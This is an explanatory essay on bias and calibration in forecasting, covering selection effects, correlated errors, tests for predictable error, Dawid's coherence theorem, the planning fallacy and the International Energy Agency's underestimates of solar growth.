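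Fortuna and Bertalanič explain this by extending the bias-variance split. For the average of N answers to each question:

Mean squared error = bias² + variance between questions + variance within questions / N

The variance between questions measures how much a model's typical error changes from one question to another. Collecting more answers to each question reduces only the variance among those answers, so it leaves the overall bias unchanged. Combining different models did not remove the overall bias either, because all 15 models' estimates were too high on average, though for five of them the bias was too small to distinguish from luck.

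Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of the three AI models, which makes their three forecasts count as about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro concludes that the models act like a single source with some noise. But part of that correlation is unavoidable when forecasters answer the same yes-or-no questions, because their errors depend on the same outcomes. Two people who always stated 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, even if they worked independently.

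When someone forecasts the same quantity every year, the correlation between errors usually fades as the years get further apart. Suppose neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.5, errors two years apart have 0.25, and the correlation keeps halving with each further year. A long record then carries about as much information as a third as many independent errors, and unlike in the table, this effective number keeps growing as the record gets longer. Seong and Lee used standard errors that allow for this kind of persistence. *Assessing the Optimistic Bias in the Natural Inflow Forecasts* (2024) proposes a similar allowance for monitoring forecasts of river flow in Brazil.

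*ForecastBench* (2024), which compares how well AI systems forecast, treats its questions as independent in its statistical tests. Its developers acknowledge that this could make differences between systems look more certain than they are, but they expect the effect to be small because the questions cover many subjects. That reason is weaker when the questions share a subject. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grantmaker, cites an analysis of 64 resolved questions about AI that found weak and inconclusive evidence of bias towards faster progress. If the errors had a correlation of 0.1, those 64 questions would provide only about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

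### How selection can make a perfect forecaster look biased

Even a large record of independent forecasts can mislead if some of the outcomes are missing. A question such as "Will this happen by 2035?" can resolve "Yes" as soon as the event happens, but it usually can't resolve "No" until the deadline passes, so the questions that resolve first are disproportionately ones where the event happened.

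Imagine a perfect forecaster who answers 200 questions. In 100 of them, the event has a 20% chance of happening within five years. In the other 100, it has a 40% chance of happening within ten years, split evenly between the first five years and the last five. After five years, the results should look like this:

| Deadline | Stated probability | Resolved "Yes" | Resolved "No" | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
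| Five years | 20% | 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Ten years | 40% | 20 | 0 | 80 |

Of the 120 resolved questions, 40 (33%) resolved as "Yes", but the average stated probability was 23%. The forecaster seems to have been ten percentage points too low on average, although every probability was exactly right.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, demonstrated this by simulating 100,000 independent events, each with its own distribution of possible dates and its own deadline. A perfect forecaster stated the true probability that each event would happen by its deadline, and Lehmann measured the forecaster's calibration at ten points in time. The forecasts looked too low at every point except the last, when all the deadlines had passed and the forecasts looked almost perfectly calibrated.

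The effect also appears in real data. In August 2024, Lehmann collected 435,259 forecasts on 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 had deadlines after that date. One asked whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026, which they had already done. Including those 35 questions raised the frequency of "Yes" outcomes for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

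Selection of this kind can also hide a real bias. If forecasters overestimate how often events will happen, a record with too many early "Yes" outcomes may make them look well calibrated. This selection can't explain the overestimates that Spiro found in the AI models' forecasts, because it makes forecasts look too low.

Lehmann's remedy is to include only questions whose deadlines have passed, which discards some questions with known answers. In the example, the analyst would keep the 100 five-year questions, and the observed frequency would match the stated 20%. With this method, long-range forecasts may take decades to evaluate. The US Geological Survey's 2008 earthquake forecasts for California cover thirty years, so they could not be tested fairly until 2038. Forecasters can avoid the delay by giving a probability for each year.

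Looking only at extreme outcomes causes a similar problem. The best forecast for the average roll of a fair die is 3.5. If we judge it only on rolls of 5 or 6, the average outcome is 5.5 and the forecast looks 2 points too low. If we keep only the sixes, it looks 2.5 points too low. The forecast looks too low because we have thrown away the low rolls that balanced the high ones.

Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, showed that judging forecasts only on extreme outcomes can reward bad forecasts. They simulated 10,000 outcomes with a standard deviation of 1 and compared an ideal forecast with one that was always 2.5 higher. Over all the outcomes, the ideal forecast had an average absolute error of 0.64, against 2.51 for the biased one. On the largest 5% of outcomes, the biased forecast had the smaller average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

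This affects a current dispute about AI weather models. Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that three such models underestimated record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that the underestimates were larger when records were broken by wider margins. They concluded that the models had trouble predicting conditions beyond those in their training data. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, reply that even an ideal forecast of the average would underestimate those cases by growing amounts, for the same reason as in the die example. The pattern is therefore consistent with the models having this weakness but doesn't establish it.

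A fairer test compares how often a system predicts a record with how often one occurs, across all days and places. Van Velthoven and colleagues did this for four newer AI systems that give probabilities. When forecasting heat far beyond the previous record two days ahead, two of the systems predicted about two-thirds as many cases as occurred, and the other two predicted more than twice as many. The leading physics-based system predicted about eight times as many. These ratios are based on only 28 cases, and the number of independent cases is probably smaller because some may belong to the same heatwave.

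Analysts should generally group forecasts by what the forecaster predicted or knew, not by what happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) distinguishes asking what the forecast was, given the outcome, from asking what the outcome will be, given the forecast. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that all 15 of their AI models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. But because Fortuna and Bertalanič sorted the questions by the true answer, some of this pattern would appear even if the models made the best possible use of the information they had.

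The recorded outcomes can also be wrong in one direction. One of the question sets that Fortuna and Bertalanič used recorded each answer only as a power of ten. If the true answer was 5,000, the key listed 1,000, so a model's correct answer of 5,000 appeared five times too high.

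## Why a forecaster should not be able to predict the next error

Suppose a forecaster has checked for luck, correlated errors and selection, and concluded that their temperature forecasts are about two degrees too low. If they forecast 20 degrees for tomorrow but expect the usual error of +2, they expect 22 degrees and should have forecast 22.

This argument has three premises:

1. A forecast states what the forecaster expects, given everything they know.
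2. The forecaster's record of past errors is part of what they know.
3. That record gives them reason to expect another error on the same side.

If all three are true, the number they stated is not what they expect.

To put this mathematically, let Y be the outcome and I be everything the forecaster knows when making the forecast. The forecaster's expectation, written E[Y | I], is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is given I. If the forecast f equals E[Y | I], the expected error is:

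E[Y − f | I] = E[Y | I] − f = 0

The same holds for any group of forecasts that the forecaster could have picked out in advance, such as those made after a cold day or after a large positive error. The size of an error can still be predictable. An economist may know that forecasts made during a recession will be further off than usual, without knowing whether they will be too high or too low.

Removing a predictable error also makes forecasts more accurate, because the mean squared error includes the square of the bias. A forecaster who says 20 when they expect 22 adds 2² = 4 to their expected squared error.

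A calibrated forecaster can still make predictable errors. Foster and Vohra give the example of weather that alternates between two dry days and two wet days. A constant 50% forecast of rain is calibrated over the whole record, and also on the odd-numbered and even-numbered days taken separately. But it always rains after two dry days, so anyone who remembers the last two days knows the next error will be +0.5.

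### The rule for revisions

A forecaster's expected future forecasts should also match their present one. Someone who gives an event a 30% chance today and expects to give it 50% next month should say 50% now. Next month they will know everything they know today and perhaps more, so their expectation of next month's forecast is already an expectation of the outcome:

E[ E[Y | I next month] | I today ] = E[Y | I today]

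Under the law of iterated expectations, today's forecast should equal the average of the forecasts that someone might make next month, weighted by their probabilities. A forecaster can still think that one direction is more likely. Suppose that next month's news has an 80% chance of lowering a 30% forecast to 20%, and a 20% chance of raising it to 70%. The average is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 70% = 30%, because the rise would be four times as large as the fall but is only a quarter as likely.

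The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the rule in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007). For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up, it says:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

If seeing a piece of evidence would raise the probability of a hypothesis, failing to see it must lower that probability. Yudkowsky illustrates this with witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. The accusers took fear in prison as proof of guilt, but they also took calm as proof, because witches supposedly put on a bold front. If the accusers were going to become more confident whatever the prisoner did, they should have been more confident before looking.

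The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a related principle, called Reflection, in *Belief and the Will* (1984). Under this principle, the probability you give an event now, supposing that you will later give it probability r, should also be r. *Reflections on reflection* (Green and Hitchcock, 1994) explains that van Fraassen supported this with a "Dutch book" argument, which shows that someone who breaks the principle would accept a set of bets that together guarantee a loss. For example, a forecaster who says 30% should be willing to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. If they are certain to say 50% next month, they will then be willing to buy the ticket back for $50, losing $20 whether or not the event happens.

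Critics of the reflection principle objected that people sometimes expect their future judgement to be worse. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses knows that the sirens' song will ruin his judgement, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. He has no reason to adopt in advance the beliefs he will hold while listening. Van Fraassen (1995) generalised the principle in response to cases like this. *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) describes the original version as being about learning, or favourable changes of belief in general.

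The objection limits the rule, but it doesn't help most forecasters. An analyst who expects to say 50% next month can reasonably stay at 30% if the reason is that a manager will insist on the change, but not if the reason is that the evidence will probably point that way.

### Tests for predictable error

Economists test forecasts by checking whether anything the forecaster already knew predicts the error. *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation* (Eva and Winkler, 2023) compares the main tests. Each is a regression, which estimates how much one quantity changes on average when another changes.

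| Test | Quantity to predict | Predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Error | None (a constant) |
| Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) | Error | The forecast itself |
| Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015) | Error of the average forecast | The latest revision to the average forecast |
| Nordhaus (1987) | Latest revision | The previous revision |

If the forecasts are expectations that use all this information, every coefficient should be zero, apart from luck.

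Mincer and Zarnowitz's test can find predictable errors that cancel out on average. Suppose that an economist's errors in forecasting growth follow this equation:

Error = 1 − 0.5 × forecast

Suppose that when an economist forecasts 4% growth, actual growth averages 3%, and when they forecast 0%, it averages 1%. If the forecasts average 2%, the average error is zero, but the economist should have made less extreme forecasts.

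Nordhaus's test applies the revision rule to a series of forecasts of the same outcome. It is good at detecting forecasters who revise too gradually. Suppose a forecaster has been saying 30%, and new evidence supports 50%. They don't want to seem erratic, so they go halfway, to 40%. With no further news, they say 45% the next month and 47.5% the month after, so anyone who sees one rise can predict another.

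Coibion and Gorodnichenko tested whether a group's average forecast also adjusts too slowly. If the average rises by one point and the outcome then tends to be half a point above the new average, the group has reacted too little. But this can happen even when every member makes the best use of what they know.

Suppose many economists all start with an inflation forecast of 2%. Each then sees different evidence, about as uncertain as their starting forecast, and so moves halfway towards what that evidence suggests. If inflation is going to be 4%, the evidence points to 4% on average and the average forecast rises to 3%, one point too low. If inflation is going to be 0%, the average forecast falls to 1%, one point too high. The average moves too little in both cases, but no economist could have corrected for this, because nobody knew the average revision when making their own forecast.

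Tests on individual forecasters avoid this problem, and they often give the opposite result. Eva and Winkler cite Bordalo and colleagues (2020), who found that individuals who raise their forecasts often raise them too far.

These tests use single-number forecasts. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, extend Nordhaus's idea to forecasts that give a probability for every possible outcome. They prove that a calibrated sequence of such forecasts must be a martingale, meaning the expected next forecast always equals the current one.

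To test this, they draw a random value from the second forecast, treat it as the outcome, and find its percentile in the first forecast. They do the same for each later pair of forecasts, then find the real outcome's percentile in the last forecast. If the sequence is calibrated, the percentiles will be independent and spread evenly between 0 and 100.

In one of their constructed examples, a forecaster correctly updates the central estimate every day but thinks the daily changes have twice their actual standard deviation. The central estimates pass Nordhaus's test because their revisions average zero and don't predict each other, but the percentiles reveal the fault by bunching towards the middle.

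The new test mainly checks whether a forecaster's successive forecasts are consistent with one another, and perfectly consistent forecasts can still be wrong. Wilkinson and Ferro point out that if the outcome were replaced with something completely unrelated, only the last percentile would change, and the test would probably not detect the change.

### Means, medians and most likely outcomes

The first premise is that a forecast is an expected value, or mean. Many forecasters report something else. Suppose a project has an 80% chance of taking 10 weeks and a 20% chance of taking 30 weeks. The mean is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 weeks, but the mode (the most likely duration) and the median are both 10 weeks.

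| Forecast | Average error | Average absolute error | Mean squared error | How often too high | How often too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | +4 | 4 | 80 | 0% | 20% |
| 14 weeks | 0 | 6.4 | 64 | 80% | 20% |

A manager who forecasts 14 weeks, the mean, for many such projects will be unbiased but too high 80% of the time. One who forecasts 10 weeks, the median, will usually be exactly right, but the projects will take four weeks longer on average. Either forecast can be right, depending on its purpose, because the median minimizes average absolute error and the mean minimizes mean squared error. Someone budgeting for a hundred projects, for example, needs the mean.

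The revision rule also fails for medians. If the manager will learn next week which duration is correct, the median has an 80% chance of staying at 10 weeks and a 20% chance of rising to 30. The average revision is therefore four weeks upwards, even though 10 weeks is the right median to give today.

Some one-sided records are still evidence of a mistake. If a forecaster claims to predict the median of a quantity such as temperature, outcomes should fall above and below the forecast equally often. If 80% fall above it, that is evidence of a mistake, whatever the average error is. The analyst therefore needs to know what the forecaster was trying to report before choosing a test.

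Probabilities for single events don't have this ambiguity. The outcome is recorded as 1 or 0, so its mean is the probability that the event happens. A forecaster who says 30% can't explain a predictable error by saying they meant the median.

### Unequal costs

Forecasters may also bias their forecasts on purpose because errors in one direction do more harm. Suppose a hospital's demand for beds is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If being one bed short does four times as much harm as having one to spare, the hospital should prepare enough beds to have an 80% chance of meeting demand, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. This requires about 108 beds. If the hospital publishes 108 as its forecast, the forecast will be about 8 beds too high on average, even though preparing 108 beds is a good plan.

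Eva and Winkler cite Elliott and colleagues (2008), who argue that economic forecasts that look biased may be the best ones for forecasters whose errors cost more in one direction than the other. This is possible, but it is also a convenient excuse, since some set of costs could explain almost any constant bias. One check is whether the bias grows when the forecaster is less certain. With a standard deviation of 20, the hospital should prepare about 117 beds.

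It is usually better to publish the forecast without a safety margin and add the margin when making the decision. Different users need different margins, and they may not know that the forecast already includes one. A planner who takes 108 as the expected demand and adds the same margin again will prepare 117 beds when 108 would have been enough.

### Learning after a real change

The second premise is that forecasters know their own record, but they may not yet know how their recent forecasts turned out. Suppose someone forecasts prices three years ahead at the start of 2020, 2021 and 2022, and an unexpected shock in mid-2022 raises prices permanently. All three forecasts will be too low, but the forecaster could not have used the first error to correct the other two, because all three were made before the shock. Eva and Winkler allow for this overlap in their statistical tests and use only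 errors that forecasters could have known at the time.

Even when forecasters know their past errors, making several in a row in the same direction may be part of sensible learning. Suppose inflation has been around 2% for many years and then jumps to 5%. A forecaster who doesn't know whether the change will last moves their forecast halfway towards the latest figure each year.

| Year | Forecast if the rise lasts | Outcome | Error | Forecast if it doesn't last | Outcome | Error |
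|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | +3 | 2% | 5% | +3 |
| 2 | 3.5% | 5% | +1.5 | 3.5% | 2% | −1.5 |
| 3 | 4.25% | 5% | +0.75 | 2.75% | 2% | −0.75 |

If the rise lasts, the forecaster makes three errors in a row on the same side. But if the rise is equally likely to be lasting or temporary, the expected error in the second year is zero, so after the first year the forecaster has no reason to expect another positive error. Real inflation also fluctuates for other reasons, so it can take several years to tell a lasting change from a temporary one. Moving the forecast halfway each time is the best rule in a standard model where lasting changes have half the variance of temporary ones.

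Andolfatto and colleagues (2008), whom Eva and Winkler cite, argue that this kind of learning can make rational forecasters' errors look predictable in short records. Farmer and colleagues (2021) extend the argument to longer records. If forecasters begin with strong beliefs about a variable's long-run level, new data can take a very long time to outweigh them.

Learning is a good explanation for a short run of errors that get smaller, but a weaker one for a bias that stays the same size, because a forecaster's errors should shrink as they learn. A sincere forecaster with strong initial beliefs might still learn slowly, but other people don't have to share those beliefs, and they can correct the forecasts themselves if the record is long enough.

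### Patterns that are visible only afterwards

The third premise is that the record gives the forecaster reason to expect another error in the same direction. A pattern found in forty years of errors does not establish this, because the forecaster in year twenty had seen only half of them. Eva and Winkler of the US Federal Reserve therefore asked whether forecasters could have used the patterns to improve their forecasts at the time.

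They used two surveys of professional forecasters in the United States, one of which began in 1968. They set aside the first 40 quarters to make an initial estimate of each bias. They then corrected each later forecast using only the data available when it was made, and updated the estimate as new results came in. Finally, they compared the squared errors of the corrected forecasts with those of the originals.

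The table shows some of their results for average forecasts made three quarters ahead. The first correction adds a constant based on the average past error. The second uses Coibion and Gorodnichenko's relationship between errors and revisions. A minus sign means the correction would have helped.

| Quantity | Change in squared error, constant correction | Change in squared error, revision-based correction |
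|---|---|---|
| Real GDP growth | +4.0% | +11.9% |
| Unemployment rate | +2.9% | +25.1% |
| Inflation (GDP deflator) | +41.6% | +2.3% |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | +7.3% | −1.5% |
| Federal funds rate | −6.1% | −20.3% |
| Ten-year Treasury yield | −29.5% | +0.1% |
| Baa corporate bond yield | −40.2% | −5.2% |

For the wider economy, forecasters who noticed a bias would usually have done better not to correct for it. The constant correction made forecasts worse for 11 of the 12 quantities, and the revision-based correction made them worse for nine.

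GDP forecasts during the pandemic show how this can happen. Economists cut their forecasts in 2020, and the revision-based correction cut them further, on the assumption that forecasters react too little to bad news. The economy then recovered faster than even the original forecasts implied. For consumer prices, the same correction would have made forecasts worse between 2007 and 2020. Most of its overall gain came in 2021 and 2022, when forecasters reacted too slowly to rising inflation.

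Forecasts of interest rates were different, because the constant correction would have improved them for all eight rates that Eva and Winkler examined. Rates fell for several decades, and forecasters repeatedly lowered their forecasts, but not far enough. This bias was stable enough to detect and correct as it was happening. The correction did not help with forecasts of the gaps between different interest rates, which suggests that forecasters were wrong about the general level of rates.

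Another bias survived in how far individuals strayed from the group. Forecasters whose previous forecast was above the group's average tended to be too high the next time, and those below it tended to be too low. They could have been more accurate by moving closer to the average. Eva and Winkler suggest that forecasters may be responding strategically to one another.

These tests can miss a real bias. If a bias is constant, a test that uses the whole record is more likely to find it than a test that has to estimate the bias from the early years. Eva and Winkler accept this, but think the main problem is that the biases change over time. They also tested only simple corrections. They cite Bianchi and colleagues (2022), who improved professional forecasts of GDP and inflation with a machine-learning algorithm that used only earlier data. So some of the errors were predictable, though not with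 the standard regressions.

For most of these economic forecasts, then, the pattern of past errors was not a good enough reason to expect the next error to be on the same side. It was a good enough reason for interest rate forecasts, so the argument against predictable error applies to them in full.

### Can forecasters doubt their own calibration?

The argument assumes that forecasters can look at their own record and conclude that something is wrong. Dawid proved a theorem about coherent forecasters that complicates this assumption. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, so that nobody can construct a set of bets that they consider fair but are certain to lose.

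Suppose this forecaster gives a probability of rain every day and learns each result before making the next forecast. Suppose we select some of the days using any rule that depends only on what the forecaster knew beforehand, such as every day with a forecast near 30% or every day that follows a wet one. Dawid showed that the forecaster must be certain that, if the number of selected days keeps growing, the proportion of wet days among them will approach the average stated probability. Coherent forecasters are therefore certain that they will be well calibrated in the long run.

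This follows from the result at the start of the section. By the forecaster's own probabilities, every error has an expected value of zero given everything that came before, so the errors are uncorrelated and tend to cancel out. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, so the average of n errors has a standard deviation of at most 1/(2√n). That is 5 percentage points for 100 days and half a point for 10,000.

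Dawid imagines a forecaster who states a median for each day's highest temperature and finds that 80% of the temperatures are above it. According to the forecaster's own probabilities, each temperature had an independent 50% chance of being above the median, so the chance of 80 or more out of 100 was less than one in a billion. But a coherent forecaster can only attribute this to luck, because their probabilities don't allow for the possibility that they are miscalibrated.

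Forecasters can't coherently correct the next forecast after choosing it, unless they learn something new. They already knew their past record when they chose the forecast, so it should already reflect everything they could learn from that record. If the same record now makes them want to change the forecast, it wasn't what they really expected.

A coherent forecaster can still learn from experience, as long as the learning is built into the forecasts. Dawid gives the example of someone who thinks rain has the same unknown chance every day and initially considers every value of that chance equally likely. After r wet days out of n, their forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2). If eight of the first ten days are wet, they forecast a 9/12, or 75%, chance of rain for the next day. Similarly, someone who suspects that their estimates tend to be too low can include that possibility from the beginning and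 use each result to update how likely they think it is.

But nobody can foresee every way they might be wrong. Dawid thought that no realistic forecaster would be certain of their own calibration, and that this cast doubt on coherence as a universal standard. He recommended that forecasters treat their own probabilities like a computer model, using them while they work and changing them when they clearly don't. He admitted that this approach was incoherent and might not improve the forecasts.

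The statistician Joseph Kadane, commenting on the paper, accepted the theorem but questioned Dawid's conclusions. He argued that a forecaster could be coherent in this sense only by deciding in advance how to respond to every future observation and scientific discovery, which no one can do. Kadane also asked when a forecaster should conclude from a finite record that they were miscalibrated, since no finite record can contradict a claim about the infinitely long run.

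The philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld went further in *Calibration, Coherence, and Scoring Rules* (1985), arguing that calibration was a poor standard for judging forecasters. Every coherent forecaster is sure of being calibrated in the long run, so that belief gives no reason to prefer one of them to another. In the short run, forecasters can look better calibrated by misreporting what they believe. Suppose it has rained on six of the nine days when a forecaster said 70%, and on the tenth day they are 95% sure of rain. If they say 70% instead of 95%, it will probably have rained on seven of those ten days, and their record will look perfect.

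Seidenfeld was right that calibration makes a bad target, which is one reason to score forecasters with a strictly proper rule such as the Brier score. But a one-sided record is still a problem. An outside observer doesn't have to share the forecaster's certainty, and can treat 80 out of 100 temperatures landing above the forecast median as strong evidence of a mistake.

Forecasters can take a similar view of themselves if they accept that their stated probabilities only approximate what they would believe after thinking about everything they know. When they check their record, they may then remember something they had left out. In *The calibration question*, the statistician Frank Lad proposes that a forecaster may attribute particular bad results to luck, but has to weigh that explanation against the possibility that they knew too little.

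## Admitting past errors without changing the forecast

Forecasters who accept that a miss was a mistake and not just bad luck still have to decide how to respond. They can explain it away by arguing that the forecast was sound and something unusual got in the way, they can admit that they were wrong, or they can change how they make the next forecast. Admitting the mistake is more honest than excusing it, but it doesn't make the next forecast more accurate.

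Suppose a builder completes one large project a year. The projects take an average of three weeks longer than forecast, with a standard deviation of five weeks, so the expected squared error is 3² + 5² = 34. The table shows the expected squared error in each year if the builder discovers the bias after the second project.

| Response after year 2 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
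| Blame the weather | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Admit that the forecasts are three weeks too short | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 34 |
| Add three weeks to each forecast | 34 | 34 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

The admission can still help the builder's clients, who can add the three weeks themselves if they know the builder hasn't already done so.

Widening the intervals only partly fixes the problem. If the errors are normally distributed, an 80% interval around an unbiased forecast should extend 6.4 weeks on either side. Around the builder's biased forecast, an interval of that width would contain only 72% of the outcomes. Extending it to 7.5 weeks on either side would restore 80% coverage, but about nine in ten of the misses would still be projects that ran past the end of the interval.

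### Students who knew they were usually late

People can know their own record and still not use it. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that your own project will go to plan even though you know that most similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross investigated it in five studies in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994). In their classroom survey, students reported finishing about two-thirds of their previous projects later than they expected.

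Researchers asked 37 students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who submitted before the records ended had predicted 33.9 days on average but took 55.5, which is 21.6 days longer. The students had also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as possible, and fewer than half finished by then. Students who predicted a later date tended to finish later, so the predictions did contain information even though they were too early on average.

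The students may have been stating hopes rather than beliefs. In the next study, students predicted when they would finish everyday tasks such as writing an essay or repairing a bicycle. They were 74% sure of meeting their predictions for academic projects, but met 37% of them. Telling some of the students that the researchers would check their accuracy made no difference.

Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud as they made a prediction. Of their thoughts, 71% were about how they would complete the project and only 1% were about problems with earlier ones. When the researchers asked, the students could remember being late. But they gave more temporary and specific reasons for their own lateness than for a friend's, which made their own seem less relevant to the next project.

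The fourth study tested whether remembering the past would help. The researchers gave 123 students a computer tutorial that took about an hour, with a deadline one or two weeks away, and the computer recorded when they finished. They randomly divided the students into three groups:

- The control group made a prediction without any prompting about the past.
- The "recall" group first reported how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. The instructions then asked them to keep those experiences in mind.
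- The "recall-relevant" group also reported their past experiences, but then had to apply them. They worked out when they would finish the tutorial if they followed their usual pattern, and described a plausible way this could happen.

| Group | Predicted days | Actual days | Average error | Average absolute error | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 5.5 | 6.8 | +1.3 | 1.8 | 29% |
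| Recall | 5.3 | 6.3 | +1.0 | 2.0 | 38% |
| Recall-relevant | 7.0 | 7.0 | +0.1 | 1.9 | 60% |

The students in the recall group had just written that they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but their predictions were no later than the control group's. Only the students who had to connect their record to the new task made unbiased predictions. Reference class forecasting, which starts from how similar projects turned out, routinely makes that connection.

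The recall-relevant predictions were still no closer to the actual finishing times. Buehler and colleagues think some students became too pessimistic and balanced out those who remained too optimistic. The control group's errors also had a standard deviation of about 2.7 days, so even removing their bias would have reduced the mean squared error by only about 18%.

The students were also right not to copy their past behaviour exactly. They finished the tutorial nearly four days before the deadline on average, much earlier than they remembered finishing similar work. The experiment can't show whether remembering the past removed the bias or whether imagining any slower scenario would have done the same.

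Other people seem more willing to use someone's record than that person is. In the last study, 123 new students each predicted when a member of the control group would finish. Nearly half mentioned that person's past experience, while 2% of the control group had mentioned their own. But the observers predicted an average of 8.5 days, which was 1.7 days too long.

### "Almost right" and "wrong only on timing"

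Experts also explain away their misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this in an almost 20-year project on political and economic forecasting. As Collins explains in *Expert Political Judgment*, each expert divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing strength, keeping its position or gaining strength at the next election. The experts made about 28,000 predictions, according to notes by Life Itself, and the average expert did about as well as random guessing.

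Tetlock asked experts about their failed predictions and found several recurring defences. Some said they had almost been right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Union to survive, for example, could argue that the hardliners' coup of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Others said they were wrong only about the timing and the event was still coming. Experts also blamed an unforeseeable outside shock, or said the conditions for their prediction had never been met.

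Any of these can be true, so Tetlock needed a way to tell whether experts were learning too little. He asked some of them in advance how likely an outcome would be if their own view was correct, and how likely if a rival view was correct. He could then use Bayes' theorem to calculate how much they should change their minds. Experts whose predictions failed generally changed their minds much less than their earlier answers implied they should.

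"Almost right" is a legitimate defence when we can measure how close the outcome was. In Quebec's 1995 referendum on independence, 49.4% voted "Yes". Someone who had forecast 52% was only 2.6 points too high, and could fairly call that a good forecast of the vote. Someone who had given independence a 95% chance couldn't use the same defence, because a vote that close is a reason to have been less confident. Forecasters who use this defence should also count their narrow successes as almost wrong.

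A forecaster can reasonably claim to have been "wrong only on timing" if they gave probabilities for several dates in advance. Suppose someone gives a government a 60% chance of falling by 2030 and a 90% chance of falling by 2035. This implies a 40% chance that it survives until 2030 and a 30% chance that it falls in the following five years. If it is still in power in 2030, it could still fall by 2035, but the forecaster should lower the probability from 90% to 0.3/0.4, or 75%, even if the original forecast was perfect.

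The delay should also reduce our trust in the forecaster. Suppose one expert gives the government an 80% chance of falling within five years, another gives it 20%, and we trust them equally. Our own probability is then 50%. If the government survives, we should trust the second expert four times as much as the first, because the second gave its survival an 80% chance and the first gave it 20%. If both repeat their forecasts for the next five years, our probability should be 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 20% = 32%. An expert who still says 80%, and insists that only the timing was wrong, has ignored the evidence from the first five years.

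An expert whose predictions nearly always come true late has a directional error in timing and should move the dates back.

### The International Energy Agency's solar projections

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* with scenarios under different policy assumptions. For years, its main scenarios projected far too little solar power. *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017), published by the campaign group Greenpeace's Unearthed, reports that the outlooks from 2002 to 2010 projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity in 2015, when it actually added 50 GW. The broadcaster DW reports that the 2010 outlook implied a total of about 85 GW by 2017, which was 315 GW too low.

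The pattern continued after these misses were known. In the IEA's 2018 central scenario, annual solar additions fell to 90 GW by 2035 (pv magazine, *IEA versus the reality of solar PV*, 2018). The IEA counted 605 GW of additions worldwide in 2025 (pv magazine, *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025*, 2026).

These outlooks are not independent tests, because the same solar boom made all of their solar projections too low. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer reviewed the outlooks from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate. Anyone correcting the solar projections would therefore have had no reason to raise those for total demand.

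When a journalist asked about the low projections in 2015, the IEA's executive director, Fatih Birol, replied that 95% of its renewable projections, covering hydropower and wind, had been "on the dot". He added that solar provided only 0.1% of the world's energy, as quoted in pv magazine's *Energy Watch Group releases PV graphics*. Solar's small share made the error less important at the time, but it didn't justify repeating the error.

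The agency's main defence is that its scenarios are not predictions, and the IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* states that none of them is a forecast. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations argues that governments had asked the IEA and its American counterpart to model what would happen if policies stayed the same, and that renewable energy grew because policies changed.

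This is a fair defence of the scenarios as answers to the question the IEA was asked. A projection that assumes unchanged policy isn't wrong just because governments change their policies. But people who use it as a forecast still need to correct it, particularly if policy keeps changing in the same direction.

The defence doesn't cover the IEA's explicit forecasts, which were also too low. PV Tech's *Is the IEA continuing to downplay global solar growth?* reports a 2019 IEA forecast of about 700 GW of new solar over the five years to 2024. PV Tech also reports growth rates from the trade body SolarPower Europe, which imply that the world added about 1,280 GW in the last three of those years alone. SolarPower Europe's count for 2025 was about a tenth higher than the IEA's, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

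Even a forecast for the current year was far off. In 2022 the IEA expected 162 GW of new solar capacity that year, and the research firm BloombergNEF's conservative forecast was 163 GW, according to PV Tech. SolarPower Europe's figures imply that about 240 GW was installed, so the IEA was not the only forecaster to expect too little.

The IEA did change its numbers every year. Koomey explains in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that it raised the starting point to match the latest data but still projected roughly constant annual additions. This kind of update doesn't remove the bias. Annual additions grew by about 28% a year between 2015 and 2025. If a forecaster had always predicted no further growth, additions would have been about 28% above the forecast after one year and about 3.4 times the forecast after five, however often the forecaster updated the starting point.

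Recent editions still include a flat path for solar additions. In the 2025 outlook's Current Policies Scenario, additions average 540 GW a year until 2035, about the same as in 2024, as Sustainability by Numbers' *Will oil and gas consumption keep rising through 2050?* points out. They average 650 GW in the outlook's other policy-based scenario, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reports that the main scenarios in the 2026 outlook changed little from the year before.

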